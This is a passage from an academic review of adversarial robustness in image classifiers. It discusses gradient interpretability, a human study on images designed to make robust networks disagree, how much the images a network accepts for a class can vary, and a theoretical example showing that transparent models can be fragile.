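Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues ran a simpler version on ImageNet. They trained Swin-B so that its class gradients would match the edges of the image, which gave 35.02% robust accuracy at 4/255. Its saliency maps followed the edges slightly more closely than those of the adversarially trained Swin-B (a correlation of 0.61 against 0.56), but its robust accuracy was 21 points lower. If matching the edges were what made a network robust, the edge-trained network should have been the more robust of the two.

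The defence "Ensemble everything everywhere" fits the same pattern, with readable gradients but about 11% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. It also weakens the argument by Tsipras and colleagues that meaningful gradients are a sign that a network isn't masking them, because the ensemble masked its gradients even though they were readable.

### Do robust networks classify as people do?

In November 2026, Reznik and colleagues tested this with images designed to make two robust networks disagree. They used four adversarially trained ImageNet networks: ResNet-101, ConvNeXt-L, ViT-B and Swin-L. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, these keep between 42.2% and 62.3% accuracy. For each pair of networks $f$ and $g$ and each pair of classes, such as lion and race car, a search adjusted the inputs of an image generator to minimise

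$$-\log f(\text{lion} \mid x) - \log g(\text{race car} \mid x).$$

This value is close to zero only if one network is nearly certain of "lion" and the other of "race car". The search used no gradients, so gradient masking couldn't affect it. The generator was trained on real photographs, so its images contained object-like shapes instead of static.

The final set had 1,008 images from eight classes. Sixty people saw 168 images each, chose between the two classes and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. Each image was judged by ten people. The main measure was how often a network's choice matched an individual person's choice, which would be 50% by chance.

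On images designed to make it disagree with another network, each network matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The majority vote of the other nine people predicted a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, so the images weren't just ambiguous. Even when all ten people agreed, the networks matched them only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time. On a second measure, which took confidence into account, the two convolutional networks matched people weakly.

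Part of this result follows from the design. The two networks always give opposite answers, so every human choice matches exactly one of them, and the average across the four networks has to be about 50%. But individual networks could have scored far from 50%. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one network's probabilities, that network scored 85.5% to 87.9%. The result with real people therefore means that none of the four networks was noticeably closer to people than the others.

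The fairer comparison used 17 other robust networks that had played no part in making the images. On average, they agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, which is substantial but less than the 81.3% agreement between people. Among the 17, higher robust accuracy wasn't associated with better agreement, although a sample that small could miss a moderate correlation.

The study included no ordinary networks, so it can't show whether robust training makes networks classify images more like people do. Reznik and colleagues describe earlier work by Golan and colleagues (2020) suggesting that it does. When images similar to the study's made an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one disagree, people tended to agree with the adversarially trained one. But adversarial training constrains a network only within a small distance of real photographs, and these images could lie far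 outside that range.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the same gap by measuring how much the images a network confidently puts in one class can vary. They started from random noise and changed it until the network assigned a probability of at least 90% to a class such as "cat". They repeated this many times and estimated the number of independent directions in which the resulting images varied. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the estimate was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. By the same measure, real photographs of one class vary in about 10 directions.

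Across 18 networks, the number fell as robust accuracy rose. Even the most robust networks still accepted vastly more images than a person would, and only the few classes with the lowest numbers showed signs of matching human perception. The method itself may produce part of the link with robustness, because if a tiny change is enough to make a network classify noise as a cat, the changed images are still almost pure noise and vary in nearly every direction.

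### Why this says little about transparent designs

The studies of gradients mostly compare networks with the same layers but different training. They show that gradients become clearer when training makes a given design more robust. Because these comparisons keep the design fixed, they can't show whether a prototype classifier or a feedforward-designed network is more robust than an ordinary one.

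A theoretical example from Tsipras and colleagues shows that a more accurate classifier can be less robust. The label is +1 or −1, and one feature equals the label 95% of the time. Another 10,000 features are mostly noise, with a standard deviation of 1, but each is shifted by 0.04 towards the label. A linear classifier that averages the 10,000 weak features is right more than 99.9% of the time. An attacker who changes each feature by 0.08 reverses all the shifts, and the classifier is then wrong more than 99.9% of the time. A linear classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, and no change smaller than 1 changes its prediction.

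Both classifiers are weighted sums that anyone can read. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, in this setting, ordinary training of a standard linear classifier gives over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training gives the robust solution. The robust classifier's gradient is much easier to read because it points to one feature instead of 10,000. Robustness and clear gradients are therefore correlated even among fully transparent models, and the ordinarily trained classifier is fragile despite being transparent.

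"Interpretable" also means different things in the two cases. A prototype classifier is meant to show which stored example led to its decision, and it can do so even when its input gradient looks like noise. ProtoPNet, for instance, pairs parts of a bird image with parts of stored examples, but this did not protect its labels from attack.
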